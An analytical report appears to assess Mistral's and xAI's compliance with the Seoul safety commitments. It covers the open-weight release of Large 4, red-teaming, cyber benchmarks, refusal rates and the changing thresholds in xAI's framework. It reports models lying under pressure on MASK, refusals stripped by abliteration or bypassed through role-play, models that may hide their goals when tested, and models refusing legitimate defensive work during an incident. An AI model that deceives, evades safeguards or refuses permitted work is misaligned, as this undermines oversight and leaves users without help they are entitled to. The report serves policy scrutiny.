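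In it, developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promise mechanisms to shut down model operations "within their control", which excludes every downloaded copy. The wording on open weights is weaker, as developers only "acknowledge" the risk that people will remove a model's safeguards, including by abliteration (editing the weights so that the model stops refusing requests), and the importance of addressing that risk without losing the benefits of openness.

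The Paris text does not require companies to publish their own frameworks or set thresholds. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the text is too weak. The criticism fits Mistral's case well, because Mistral had missed the deadline in an earlier voluntary pledge and could sign this one without first fulfilling it.

### Mistral's side of the argument

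Mistral does not seem to have publicly explained why the framework is missing, so its likely defence has to be inferred from what it has said on related subjects.

Mistral's easiest defence would be that it doesn't build frontier AI, and its models had fallen behind the leaders by the deadline. But its marketing described Large 4 under the heading "Frontier performance", and Ortiz reports that the company presents it as comparable to the best closed models. Some of this marketing is narrower than it sounds, since Mistral also writes of "the frontier of open models", which refers only to open models.

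The bigger problem with this defence is that the signatories promised to publish a framework as companies, whether or not they had a leading model when the deadline came. Cohere, G42 and Naver aren't usually ranked alongside OpenAI or Anthropic, and all of them published one. METR even offers a template called "AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI". If Mistral's models really are too weak to be dangerous, the company could write a short framework that sets its thresholds, explains why its models are far below them, and lists the test results that would change that assessment.

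Mistral's second argument is that openness helps people check and defend their systems. In 2023 it called community-backed development the surest way to fight bias. Its chief scientist, Guillaume Lample, told Ortiz that companies can safely build cyber defences on open-weight models because nobody can suddenly withdraw them. Openness does have this benefit, and paragraph VIII of the Seoul commitments allows outsiders to help assess a model.

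But outsiders can examine the weights only after release, while the Seoul assessment has to come before it. Studying the weights also won't show which risks Mistral considers intolerable. And Mistral doesn't extend the principle to everything it sells. Stanford's reviewers found that its terms prohibited vulnerability testing of its products. Ortiz reports that Mistral advertises Large 4 as strong at both offensive and defensive cybersecurity. That makes a published cyber threshold more useful, because buyers and the public would want to know how much offensive capability Mistral considers too much.

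Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told CNBC in September 2026 that the American safety debate had been a cover for rivals' "negligence" and that Mistral would not slow down, according to Constantin (2026), in *'A cover for the negligence'*. He may be right about his rivals, but refusing to slow down is an odd position for a signatory of paragraph IV, which obliges a company to stop developing a model if it can't keep the risk below its threshold. The refusal and the commitment are compatible if Mistral expects never to reach a threshold, but outsiders can't check that expectation without knowing the thresholds.

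The most principled argument is that the law should regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying models. Mensch made this case on X in November 2023, while the EU was negotiating the AI Act. He wanted binding product-safety rules that increased with the risk of the use, so that a medical tool would face stricter rules than a video game. He also thought the voluntary commitments then in circulation were worth little, though Mistral signed a voluntary commitment six months later.

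Mensch's scepticism about voluntary pledges has held up rather well, partly because Mistral did not keep its own. But his objection to rules for models comes too late to justify breaking the Seoul promise, because Mistral had already agreed to such rules by signing. Regulating uses instead also suits open weights badly, because a law on uses, like a research licence, is hard to enforce against an anonymous person who runs a downloaded model at home.

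## What was done about risk before the weights of Mistral Large 4 were released?

Mistral let outsiders test Large 4 for about three weeks before publishing the weights on 29 October 2026, and measured how often the model refuses to help with hacking. During those weeks it noticed that Large 4 might help people carry out real attacks. It published the weights anyway and said it would improve the safeguards later.

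### Three weeks in October

The public preview opened on 6 October. Customers could send requests to the model on Mistral's servers, where the company could moderate them, but nobody could download it. Mistral announced that it would release the weights by the end of the month. Until then it was "red-teaming" the model, which means having people attack it to find its weaknesses, with cybersecurity leaders, vetted partners and state authorities. They were to use the same model with "reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities".

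Testing the model with few refusals was a good choice, because anyone who downloads it can strip them out, and testers who meet few refusals learn more about what an attacker could do. It is harder to tell what the testers found. Mistral AI quotes Booz Allen, which tested the model and found it about as good at detecting vulnerabilities in source code as other leading models. That result concerns the model's value to defenders, and is weak evidence of how much it would help an attacker. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Mistral also had government testers, but Mistral describes them only in general terms, so it is unclear whether a specialist institute was among them.

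Meanwhile, Mistral kept training the model with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, gets feedback and learns to favour what works. Mistral AI says three more weeks of this training produced large gains in coding and defensive cybersecurity, and that it sees "no signs of saturation". It published the weights of the improved version on 29 October.

Most of the reported feedback from testers was about the product. Testing with governments and corporate users helped improve the model's performance, according to Reuters' *Mistral AI Publicly Releases Large 4, Targets Cybersecurity Users* (2026). Stanciuc reports that testers wanted more control over how long the model thinks, so Mistral added two shorter reasoning modes.

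The main finding about risk came from Mistral's own developers, who saw that Large 4 could potentially help with real attacks, according to Antipov (2026) in *Нейросеть для защиты, которую можно использовать для атак*, an article on a Russian security news site. In the requests Mistral monitored, the model refused to attack live targets. Cornelißen (2026) writes in *Mistral Large 4* that Mistral plans to tighten the safeguards over the coming months, but that people running the weights themselves get such updates only with new versions. An attacker could avoid the tighter safeguards by keeping the October version.

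The licence does little about misuse. Mistral based it, the Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight License, on the permissive MIT License. Cornelißen reports that anyone may use the model, change it, train it further and pass it on, including commercially. Companies that sell access to models as a service need a separate licence from Mistral, which protects Mistral's hosting business. Cornelißen also reports that Mistral had not yet published a detailed technical report when it released the weights.

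### What Large 4 can do

Mistral promotes Large 4 as a tool for defending software, and most of its published risk-related results concern hacking. The table gives the three main scores. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, runs the Cyber Index, which includes the CyberGym-E2E test.

| Test | What the model has to do | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Solve 40 exercises taken from security competitions | 93% (preview) |
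| CyberGym-E2E | Find, reproduce and patch real memory-safety bugs in open-source C and C++ projects | 82% (preview), 79% (released model) |
| Artificial Analysis Cyber Index | Find flaws in a codebase, reproduce them, and patch them without breaking the software | 51% (released model) |

The 82% probably belongs in the CyberGym-E2E row, since Mistral describes that test as reproducing a real vulnerability in open-source software and then patching it.

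The preview solved about 37 of the 40 Cybench exercises, a score of 93%. With only about three left to solve, the test can measure little further progress. The exercises are also competition puzzles designed to be solvable. Breaking into a company's network takes other skills as well, such as staying unnoticed, and a high Cybench score is weak evidence of those.

CyberGym-E2E is closer to real work. A memory-safety bug lets a program read or write memory it shouldn't touch, and attackers can sometimes use one to take control of the machine. To reproduce the bug, the model must produce an input that triggers it. Defenders do this to prove that a flaw is real before they fix it, and attackers do it as the first step towards exploiting the flaw. Patching is the only part of the work that helps defenders but not attackers.

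Mistral's 82% was the highest score of any model on that test, but several leading closed models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored near zero because they refused the task. The ranking therefore partly reflects willingness to attempt it and doesn't show that Large 4 is better at hacking.

In Mistral's own chart, two Chinese open models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (57%) and MiMo-V2.6-Pro (56%), score higher than the released Large 4 on the overall Cyber Index. The French trade publication LeMagIT, in *Mistral ouvre les poids de Mistral Large 4* (2026), considers that Artificial Analysis's tests confirm Mistral's claims about cybersecurity but expose gaps in the model's programming.

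The preview also had abilities that Mistral had not explicitly trained for. In internal tests it was useful for analysing malware, ranking vulnerabilities by urgency and writing rules to detect attacks. These uses are all defensive, but they are a reason to test widely before release, because a developer can't identify everything a model can do from what it was trained on.

Outside cybersecurity, Large 4 is well behind the leaders. Cornelißen reports that it scored 26 on Artificial Analysis's general Intelligence Index, compared with 59 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32 for the Chinese open models GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. This gap supports the argument that Large 4 isn't frontier AI, but the argument is weaker for hacking, where Mistral said the preview ranked among the world's top five models.

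### Was the released model the one people tested?

The testers started with the 6 October preview, but the version Mistral published had three more weeks of training, much of it aimed at the skills they were testing.

There was little time for a second round, since the release came 23 days after the preview. If the extra training began when the preview opened, Mistral had the finished weights for about two days before it published them. Mistral may have started the training earlier, and it may have given testers updated versions along the way. Mistral did test the final version, since its refusal rate is for the released model. It is less clear whether the red-teamers with reduced moderation ever did.

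Their results may no longer be a fair guide, because the model got much better at completing tasks through a computer's command line, which hackers also use. Its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests this skill, rose from 28% to 41%.

The hacking scores, by contrast, seem to have fallen, from 82% to 79% on CyberGym-E2E, but the two figures may not be comparable. LeMagIT describes Artificial Analysis's tests as revised, and Mistral's coding results suggest the same. The preview scored 49.8% on Artificial Analysis's Coding Agent Index, the average of its scores on three tests (61.7%, 59.4% and 28.3%). The released model scored 41% on the third test, which should have raised the average to about 54% if the other two scores had stayed the same, but it scored 48% on the index. Either it got much worse at the other two tests in three weeks, or the tests had changed. The three-point drop on CyberGym-E2E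 therefore isn't good evidence that the model became worse at hacking.

The phrase "expanded cyber capabilities" is also unclear. If Mistral only removed filters and loosened refusals, the testers worked with roughly what a determined downloader would have. If it also trained the testers' version further on hacking, they worked with something stronger than the public preview, which would make the test more cautious. Mistral could have avoided the problem by finishing the training and giving the testers the final weights before publishing them, which would have delayed the release by perhaps three weeks.

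### What a refusal rate of 96.6% means

Mistral AI reports that Large 4 refused 96.6% of malicious cyber requests on average, up from 95% for the preview. In its comparison with other open models, Kimi K3 refused 94%, GLM-5.3 87%, Google's Gemma 4 31B 84% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 51%. The refusal chart does not include DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, the two models that beat Large 4 on the Cyber Index.

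The requests came from the cyber-related parts of three public test sets that cover many kinds of harm. JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT contain harmful requests to a chatbot, and AgentHarm contains harmful tasks for a model that can use tools.

If the model refuses 96.6% of requests, it doesn't refuse the other 3.4%, or about one in 29, compared with about one in 20 for the preview. Someone with a bad purpose can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 3.4% chance of success, 20 attempts would give roughly even odds of at least one answer. This is only a rough guide, because real attempts aren't independent. The model may refuse a blunt request every time and answer a reworded one at once. Some answers may also be useless, so the rate may overstate the danger.

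An average can also hide a low score on one set. A model that refused everything in the two chatbot sets and 90% of the tasks in AgentHarm would average 96.7%. Yet AgentHarm, where the model acts on its own, is arguably the set that matters most for hacking.

More importantly, the figure describes only the unmodified model, and retraining can remove refusals. A more informative test would have been to spend a few days trying to remove them and then measure the rate again, along with the hacking scores.

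*Hannibal Mistral*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that even unmodified versions of several earlier Mistral models, including Large 3 and Medium 3.5, failed to refuse harmful requests once the tester asked them to play a character. Large 4 may be better, and its high refusal rate on plain requests is some evidence that it is. But that rate doesn't show whether Large 4 would still refuse when asked to play a character.

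The refusals that Mistral saw while monitoring the preview are encouraging, but those customers were using Mistral's servers. Anyone planning a real attack knew that the weights would be out by the end of the month and had good reason to wait for them.

### Defenders and attackers get the same file

Mistral argues that defenders need a model that won't refuse them and that nobody can switch off. *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) describes two events from the summer of 2026 that support this. In June, the US government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and customers went without them for almost three weeks. In July, OpenAI models breached Hugging Face's servers during testing. Hugging Face's staff tried to use Anthropic's models in the response, but the models declined many of the tasks because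 of their safeguards, so the staff used an open model from Z.ai instead.

Banks had a similar problem earlier in the year. Anthropic allowed only selected partners to use Mythos, a model capable of autonomous attacks according to early analysis. In May, Mistral was developing a security product for banks without access to Mythos, according to The Star's *Mistral developing new AI model for banks lacking Mythos access* (2026). Organisations that can't get the best defensive tool have good reason to want one they can run themselves.

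The Hugging Face case is the best evidence for Mistral's argument, but it also shows that a usable open model already existed. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, answers that companies may not be able to trust Chinese models, which could leak secrets or fall under future export controls. The worry about leaks is reasonable, but the worry about export controls is hard to reconcile with Stock's other point, that once weights are public "it's impossible to cut off access". That is just as true of Chinese weights that a company has already downloaded.

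Mistral advertises a model that does defensive work without needless refusals and also refuses malicious requests, but these two aims conflict. A model can manage both when the malicious request is obvious, as it tends to be in a test set. But a request to reproduce a software flaw looks the same whether it comes from the software's maintainer or from someone who wants to break into a hospital that uses it, and the model can't check who is asking. Stanciuc reports that some customers already run teams of Large 4 agents that probe their own applications for ways in, and the same agents could be used to probe other people's applications.

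When a company hosts a model, it can watch for misuse and step in. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes attackers who used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models between December 2025 and August 2026, and finds that AI lets them work faster and on more targets with fewer resources. Anthropic says that it disrupted the activity in every case and strengthened its safeguards afterwards, though it can count only the attackers it caught. Mistral can monitor and intervene in this way only for customers of its own service.

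Mistral recognises that some hacking ability calls for vetting. Antipov reports that the company is preparing a separate version of Large 4 for security testing, which it will give only to vetted corporate partners. The partners may use it only on their own systems or on systems whose owners have explicitly agreed. These rules are sensible, but they protect less than they seem to because the public weights are a good starting point for building a similar version without the rules.

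Mistral could have taken a middle course by giving the weights privately to vetted defenders, under contract, and delaying the public release. The defenders would have had a model that no provider could switch off and that refused as few requests as they needed. Small organisations would have lost out, but few of them could run Large 4 themselves. Cornelißen reports that the standard version needs eight Nvidia B300 processors and the compressed version four GB300s. The cost of this hardware also keeps out casual attackers, but not criminal groups with money or access to somebody else's servers.

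The best defence of the release is that it probably added little to what attackers already had. Two open models scored higher on the Cyber Index, and an older DeepSeek model refused only about half of the malicious requests in Mistral's test. Every developer can make this argument about every release, even as open models as a group get better at hacking. But it is still stronger than the appeal to defenders' needs, because it directly concerns how much harm the release could do.

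### The eight Seoul paragraphs, applied to Large 4

In the table, Large 4 counts as covered by the Seoul commitments, and publishing its weights counts as deployment. "No public evidence" marks items that a company would set out in its safety framework. Mistral apparently has not published a framework, but it may have done these things privately.

| Seoul paragraph | What Mistral did for Large 4 | Result |
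|---|---|---|
| I. Assess risks across the life cycle | Red-teaming with reduced moderation, plus hacking and refusal tests, but it changed the model while outsiders were testing it | Partly met |
| II. Set thresholds for severe risk | Would be in the framework | No public evidence |
| III. Set out mitigations | Trained the model to refuse, published the refusal rate and planned vetted access to a separate security version | Partly met |
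| IV. Hold the model back if risk stays above the threshold | Went ahead, without a public threshold to check the decision against | No public evidence |
| V. Keep improving mitigations | Raised the refusal rate from 95% to 96.6% and promised more work, which won't reach existing copies | Partly met |
| VI. Assign roles and resources | Would be in the framework | No public evidence |
| VII. Report publicly | Published scores and a warning about attacks, with the detailed technical report still to come | Partly met |
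| VIII. Explain how outsiders take part | Described the kinds of testers and their access, but there is no public framework whose compliance they could assess | Partly met |

Paragraph IV matters most, and Mistral might well have complied with it. If its threshold for hacking had been that a model must not give attackers substantially more help than the open models they can already download, Large 4 would probably have stayed below it, judging by the Cyber Index. Under a stricter threshold, such as one that ruled out any model able to reproduce most known bugs in open-source software, Mistral would have had to keep the weights private. Mistral's warning that the model may help with real attacks is compatible with either threshold, so it doesn't show whether the company broke its promise. That depends on which threshold Mistral had in mind, if it had one.

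The result for paragraph I also depends on which risks count. Governments at the Seoul summit named help with chemical or biological weapons as one that might, and neither hacking scores nor a refusal rate for cyber requests measures that risk. Large 4 would need tests in chemistry and biology, ideally on a version modified not to refuse requests.

The EU's rules may have required such tests. Mistral's documentation on its legal site classifies its previous flagship, Large 3, simply as a "General Purpose AI Model". If Large 4 falls into the higher class of models with systemic risk, as its likely training computation suggests, the EU AI Office should have received a Model Report that considers weapons of mass destruction. In that case, the office should know much more about the risks of Large 4 than the people who downloaded it.

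## How did xAI's risk policy change between 2025 and 2026?

Unlike Mistral, xAI published a risk policy by the Paris deadline, releasing a draft in February 2025. The first full version followed in August, a revision in December and a largely new text in June 2026. Over those 16 months, xAI made a firmer promise about when it will release a model. It first left the limits behind that promise blank, then published two numbers, and later removed them from the text.

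In the table, CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and MASK is a test of whether a model lies under pressure.

| | February 2025 | August 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Draft | First full version | Revision to comply with California's SB 53 | New text in the terms of the EU Code of Practice |
| Models covered | Future models not yet in development | xAI's models, including those already in service | Same | Frontier models, throughout their life cycle |
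| Risks covered | Malicious use (CBRN and cyber), loss of control | Same | Same, with California's definition of catastrophic risk | CBRN, offensive cybersecurity, loss of control, harmful manipulation |
| Thresholds | "X%", with examples | Answers under 1 in 20 restricted queries, lies on under 1 in 2 MASK questions | Same two | Mentions "risk tiers" and thresholds but states none |
| Condition for release | Adequate safeguards, meaning scores within the thresholds | Meet both limits, though benefits may outweigh a bad score | Same, plus a review before deployment | xAI must judge the systemic risks acceptable |

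### A draft with the numbers left blank

The file name of xAI's draft *Risk Management Framework* (2025) gives the date as 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened, so xAI only just met the Seoul deadline. xAI also stores a revised copy dated 20 February, which adds an exception that lets Grok answer dangerous requests if the information is "already readily and easily available". Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, places the draft's publication at the "AI Seoul Summit in February", and so does a TechCrunch article that the blog 512 Pixels quotes in *xAI Has Failed to Publish Final Version of Its Safety Policy*. They must have meant Paris, because the Seoul summit was in May 2024.

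xAI wrote that the draft would apply to "future models not currently in development", which left out more than one might expect. According to a list of training dates that xAI published in December 2025, Grok 3 and Grok 4 both began training around September 2024. Read literally, the draft covered neither of them, and xAI replaced it before releasing any model that it did cover.

xAI wrote "X%" in place of each threshold and gave an example value. The examples were 15% for the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which asks about practical laboratory work with viruses and on which expert virologists average 22.1%, 30% for the hacking exercises of Cybench, and under 50% for MASK. xAI also suggested limits on how strongly a model may value gaining power, spreading AIs like itself and protecting its own values from change. No later version contains those limits.

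It isn't clear from the draft what exceeding one of these figures would have meant. On WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology knowledge, xAI's example limit was 65%, but GPT-4 had already scored 82.2% according to xAI's own reference figures. If the limit applied to what a model knows, it would have ruled out most useful models. xAI may instead have meant the score after the model refuses dangerous questions.

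Paragraph II of the Seoul commitments asks for thresholds, the reasoning behind them and examples of intolerable situations. The draft gave an example of the harm xAI had in mind, more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. But xAI left the thresholds for malicious use to "a future version", so the draft did not meet the central demand.

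xAI promised that future version within three months. It missed the date, 10 May, as the watchdog group The Midas Project pointed out, according to Çelebi. In July it launched Grok 4 without a system card, the safety report that developers usually publish alongside a model, as Nolan reported in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* (2025).

### Two limits in August 2025

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) came out on 20 August, more than three months late, and covers the models xAI already had in service. It sets two "risk acceptance criteria" for deploying a system. The system must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about biology and chemistry, and it must lie on fewer than 1 in 2 MASK questions.

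The restricted queries come from an internal test xAI built with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. xAI describes five steps towards a biological or chemical weapon for which its models should not give detailed help: planning, getting around controls on supplies, obtaining materials, understanding what makes a pathogen dangerous, and laboratory methods. Filters monitor conversations for these topics and interrupt with a short refusal.

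Suppose the test has 200 restricted queries. The system would pass if it answered 9 of them (4.5%) but fail if it answered 10 (5%), because the rate must be less than 1 in 20. On a test of that size, a system that would answer 6% of such queries in the long run would still pass by luck roughly one time in four. xAI doesn't give the size of its test.

A pass would also be weak evidence of safety against a persistent user. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the watchdog AI Lab Watch, criticised both limits in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* (2025). He pointed out that xAI doesn't specify whether the limit applies when users try to trick the model. If one trick works reliably, an attacker can use it every time, even if the average rate is low. He would prefer xAI to have people attack the safeguards and publish the results.

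xAI has not published a score on this test. In xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), which came out on the same day as the framework, the model answered between 0% and 1% of several thousand harmful requests, even when xAI added standard tricks. But those requests state a clear criminal intent, and a careful weapon-maker would leave that out. Stein-Perlman found that in the week after publication Grok 4 still answered a direct request for a way to make sarin, a nerve agent, though it stopped soon afterwards.

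The closest figures are a year newer. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, from July 2026, reports that the model refused 97.9% of dangerous biology queries and 96.7% of dangerous chemistry queries with all safeguards on. It therefore answered 2.1% and 3.3%, both below 1 in 20. If these queries resemble the restricted ones, xAI would have met its limit, but xAI doesn't connect these results to the limit.

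The framework has no threshold for cyberattacks. xAI argued that independent tests had found its models less able than a human professional, so training them to refuse was enough. According to Stein-Perlman, the Grok 4 card originally named the UK AI Security Institute as the tester. He says xAI removed the name a day or two later without announcing the change or updating the card's date, and he doesn't know why.

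xAI also weakened some promises between the draft and the August version. In the draft it wrote that, on learning of an imminent catastrophe, it "would immediately notify" law enforcement, cut off the accounts involved and shut down the system if necessary. In August each "would" became "may". The draft counts safeguards as adequate "only if" the model scores within the thresholds, and the August version drops that sentence. It keeps a passage from the draft under which the benefits of a release may outweigh the risks that a particular benchmark shows.

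Still, the August version is the first to meet the literal wording of paragraph II, because it sets levels that outsiders can compare with a score. It does less well on the duty to explain those levels. xAI describes how it chose the five steps with help from SecureBio, RAND and others, but gives no reason for choosing 1 in 20 or 1 in 2.

### The MASK limit, and the model that broke it

The tester asks the model each of MASK's 1,000 questions in two ways, once giving it a reason to lie and once neutrally, to find out what it believes. In one example, the model plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. An answer counts as a lie if the model has a consistent belief and contradicts it under pressure.

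A model that lies on 490 of the 1,000 questions, or 49%, meets xAI's limit. Evasive answers don't count as lies, which makes the limit even looser. Stein-Perlman reports that Grok 2, an earlier xAI model, lied on 63% of questions, answered honestly on 14%, and evaded or gave no clear belief on the other 23%. A model that lied on 49% of questions and had the same 23% of evasive or unclear answers would pass, even though it lied in about 64% of the cases where it took a position.

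Stein-Perlman's more serious objection is that MASK has almost nothing to do with losing control of an AI. It mostly measures whether a model will say something false because its instructions call for it, not whether the model secretly pursues its own goals. A model with secret goals might answer honestly whenever it suspected a test. xAI partly concedes this in the framework, warning that a model may change its behaviour if it recognises a test. One commenter on the post noted that models know they aren't zoo employees, which suggests that some of what MASK counts as lying is play-acting.

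A stated limit on MASK at least lets outsiders catch a company that exceeds it. On 26 August, six days after publishing the framework, xAI reported in its *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) that a coding model it was releasing had a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, well above the limit of 50%. xAI argued that the result raised no serious concerns because it didn't expect people to use the model widely as a general-purpose assistant. Yet in the same card it wrote that the model "can be used as a general-purpose chat model", and gave that as its reason for running the usual tests. xAI's better argument was that the model was weaker than Grok 4 at potentially dangerous tasks, but the limit makes no exception for weaker models.

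The Information's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* (2025) treated the release as a violation and quoted Stein-Perlman's complaint that xAI was "trying to do so quietly". The passage about benefits outweighing a bad score might have given xAI a defence, but xAI didn't use it in the card. About a week after his post, Stein-Perlman wrote on AI Lab Watch's copy of *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that xAI had not replied to the criticism.

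The table shows the MASK scores of xAI's models up to August 2026. The figures for Grok 4 Fast come from *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a page in Microsoft's catalogue of AI models.

| Model | Date of card | Dishonesty rate | Under the 50% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 43% | Yes |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | 71.9% | No |
| Grok 4 Fast | September 2025 | 47% with reasoning, 63% without | Only with reasoning |
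| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | 27%, on a modified MASK | Yes |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | 0.67%, on MASK-Rectified | Limit no longer in the framework |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 1.90%, on MASK-Rectified | Limit no longer in the framework |

Grok 4 Fast also had trouble with xAI's limit on how often a model may lie. Users can turn off its reasoning to get faster answers, and in that mode it lies more often than the limit allowed.

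The earlier score of 27% and the later scores of under 1% are mostly not comparable. For Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6, xAI used MASK-Rectified, which no longer counts an answer as a lie when the model is obviously and knowingly playing a role. This is a sensible correction for questions like the one about mammoths. But xAI changed the grading and the model at the same time, so the new scores don't show how much more honest its models became.

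### December 2025: the same limits under a new law

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, brought these voluntary policies closer to being obligations. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to TensorFeed. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and, The Information stresses, abide by it. A company that breaks its own policy may therefore now be breaking the law as well as risking embarrassment.

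xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) carries the date 30 December, and its file name has 31 December, so xAI published it just before the law took effect. xAI states in it that the framework complies with the act. Most of the text is the August version under a new name. In one place a stray footnote and page number from the old file sit in the middle of a sentence about a biology test.

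The main change in scope was that xAI replaced its own threshold of more than 100 deaths with the law's definition of "catastrophic risk": a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's or user's control. The new definition is broader because it counts injuries and includes harm that a model causes by itself.

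xAI also added some procedure. It now promised to review test results and safeguards before deployment, and to consider risks such as a model evading oversight before using it widely inside the company. The people responsible for particular risks would audit whether staff follow the framework.

xAI left the two limits unchanged. It also kept the sentence saying that it planned to add more thresholds, although it had added none in four months. One candidate for a new threshold was AgentHarm, the set of harmful tasks that Mistral used to measure Large 4's refusal rate. Grok 4 complied with 14% of those tasks in August 2025, and xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) gives a rate of 30% for the model released the following April. The framework set no limit for this test, so the increase had no consequence under it. The card also gives no rate for the 1-in-20 limit. xAI wrote only that its input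 filter refuses "almost all" direct requests for restricted chemical and biological knowledge.

The December version therefore does about as well against the Seoul commitments as the August one, though it better explains which risks would be intolerable. The main improvement is that the policy is now backed by law.

### June 2026: "risk tiers" without the tiers

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), effective 30 June, follows the vocabulary of the EU Code of Practice, whose safety chapter xAI has signed. It takes over the Code's four risk areas, which adds harmful manipulation to xAI's earlier list.

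Several changes are improvements. xAI now promises a full risk assessment at least once a year, and says it may also run smaller checks after events such as a model update or a serious incident. The February and December 2025 versions mentioned checks before deployment, but no earlier version set a yearly minimum. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists a timetable for testing among the features it finds across companies' policies. xAI is also more candid about hacking. In December it still relied on its models being worse than a human professional, but by June it wrote that frontier models working as agents can already give attackers "meaningful uplift".

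The release rule is stricter too. xAI "will only proceed" with developing, selling or using a model if it judges the systemic risks acceptable, with a margin of safety. xAI removed the passage about benefits outweighing a bad score and the exception for information that is easy to find. On paper, this is the closest xAI has come to paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments, the promise to hold back a model whose risks are too high.

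But the framework no longer defines "too high". It sets no numerical threshold for any of the four areas. The 1-in-20 limit and the MASK limit are gone, as are the names of the tests, the casualty figures and the list of steps towards a biological weapon. xAI writes that it reviews "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" and considers "whether a threshold has been reached", but it doesn't define any tiers or thresholds. The only figures left concern matters such as yearly reviews and security standards.

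xAI may have given the EU AI Office a fuller version, since the Code requires companies to share more with the regulator than with the public. Publishing the tiers is possible, though. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section headed "Risk tiers" that covers the same four areas. SB 53 may be another reason for the omission, because a company that must abide by its published policy takes a legal risk with every number it publishes. That is only a guess, and xAI doesn't explain the change in the framework. In the Grok 4.5 card, a few weeks later, it described the MASK score as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result", which is the opposite of how it had used the test since August 2025.

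The missing numbers matter because xAI still relies on them. The *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) cites xAI's June framework as the document that "defines the capability thresholds" and reports that Grok 4.6 scores below them on dangerous biological and chemical knowledge. The framework contains no thresholds, so readers cannot use it to check that result.

xAI treats VCT as one of its threshold tests, and the card reports that Grok 4.6 scored 67.4% on it with safeguards off. If that score is below the threshold, the threshold is more than three times the 22.1% that expert virologists average. xAI's example threshold in the February 2025 draft was 15%, though the two figures may not measure quite the same thing, since the draft's may have allowed for refusals. In August 2025, when Grok 4 scored 60% to 71% on the text-only part of the test, xAI called the model's expert-level biology its "area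 of highest concern". A year later it took a similar score as a sign of "limited actionable uplift" for people who already have training. xAI may have good evidence for the change, but paragraph II obliges it to explain how it set the threshold, and the June framework doesn't do so.

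## Do xAI's policies cover the release of weights, and did Grok 2.5 meet them?

xAI's risk policies contain no rule about publishing weights. The company nevertheless published the weights of Grok 2.5 on 23 August 2025, three days after the first full version of its policy came out. On a plain reading that policy covered Grok 2.5, but xAI released no test results to show that the model met its two limits. The one relevant score comes from outside researchers, and it is worse than the limit on lying allowed. The release probably added little danger even so, because people could already download stronger models.

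### What the four documents contain

None of the four versions of xAI's policy contains the phrases "open source" or "open weights". In the first three, "open" appears almost only in "open-ended", which describes the answers in a biology test. "Weights" first appears in the December 2025 version, which lists "encryption of model weights" among xAI's defences against theft. The June 2026 version uses the phrase in the same way.

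The word "release" is far more common. Near the start of every version, xAI describes the document as its approach to risks from the "development, deployment, and release" of its models. That makes it hard for xAI to argue that its policies ignore releases. But xAI doesn't define the word, and it could mean launching a new Grok for customers.

Four passages come close to the subject of published weights.

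| Passage | February 2025 | August 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits may outweigh a bad score for some "type of release" | Yes, with an example of general release | Yes, with an example of release to trusted parties | Same as August | Gone |
| Models may give dangerous information that is already easy to find | Yes, in the copy dated 20 February | Yes | Yes | Gone |
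| Mitigations take account of the "release and distribution strategy" | No | No | No | Yes |
| "Downstream modifiers" can report incidents | No | No | No | Yes |

The passage on benefits in xAI's February draft was close to an argument for open weights. xAI gave the example of a model with a high risk of misuse for hacking, which "may be beneficial to release overall" if it helped defenders more than attackers. Mistral defends the release of Large 4 in much the same way. In August, xAI changed the example so that such a model might be beneficial to release "to certain trusted parties", which describes vetted access rather than a public download.

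The general sentence still allowed an exception for a type of release, such as publishing weights. xAI could have used that exception to defend Grok 2.5 by naming the test on which the model did badly and explaining why the benefits outweighed the risks, but it did neither.

The exception for information that is easy to find concerns single answers. xAI doesn't extend it to whole models by arguing that an old model is harmless once better ones are free to download, and its own policy gives a reason to be careful with that argument. In August, xAI warned that AI could "help automate knowledge compilation" for weapons. A model that collects and organizes scattered facts gives more help than the facts alone, even if all of them are on the internet.

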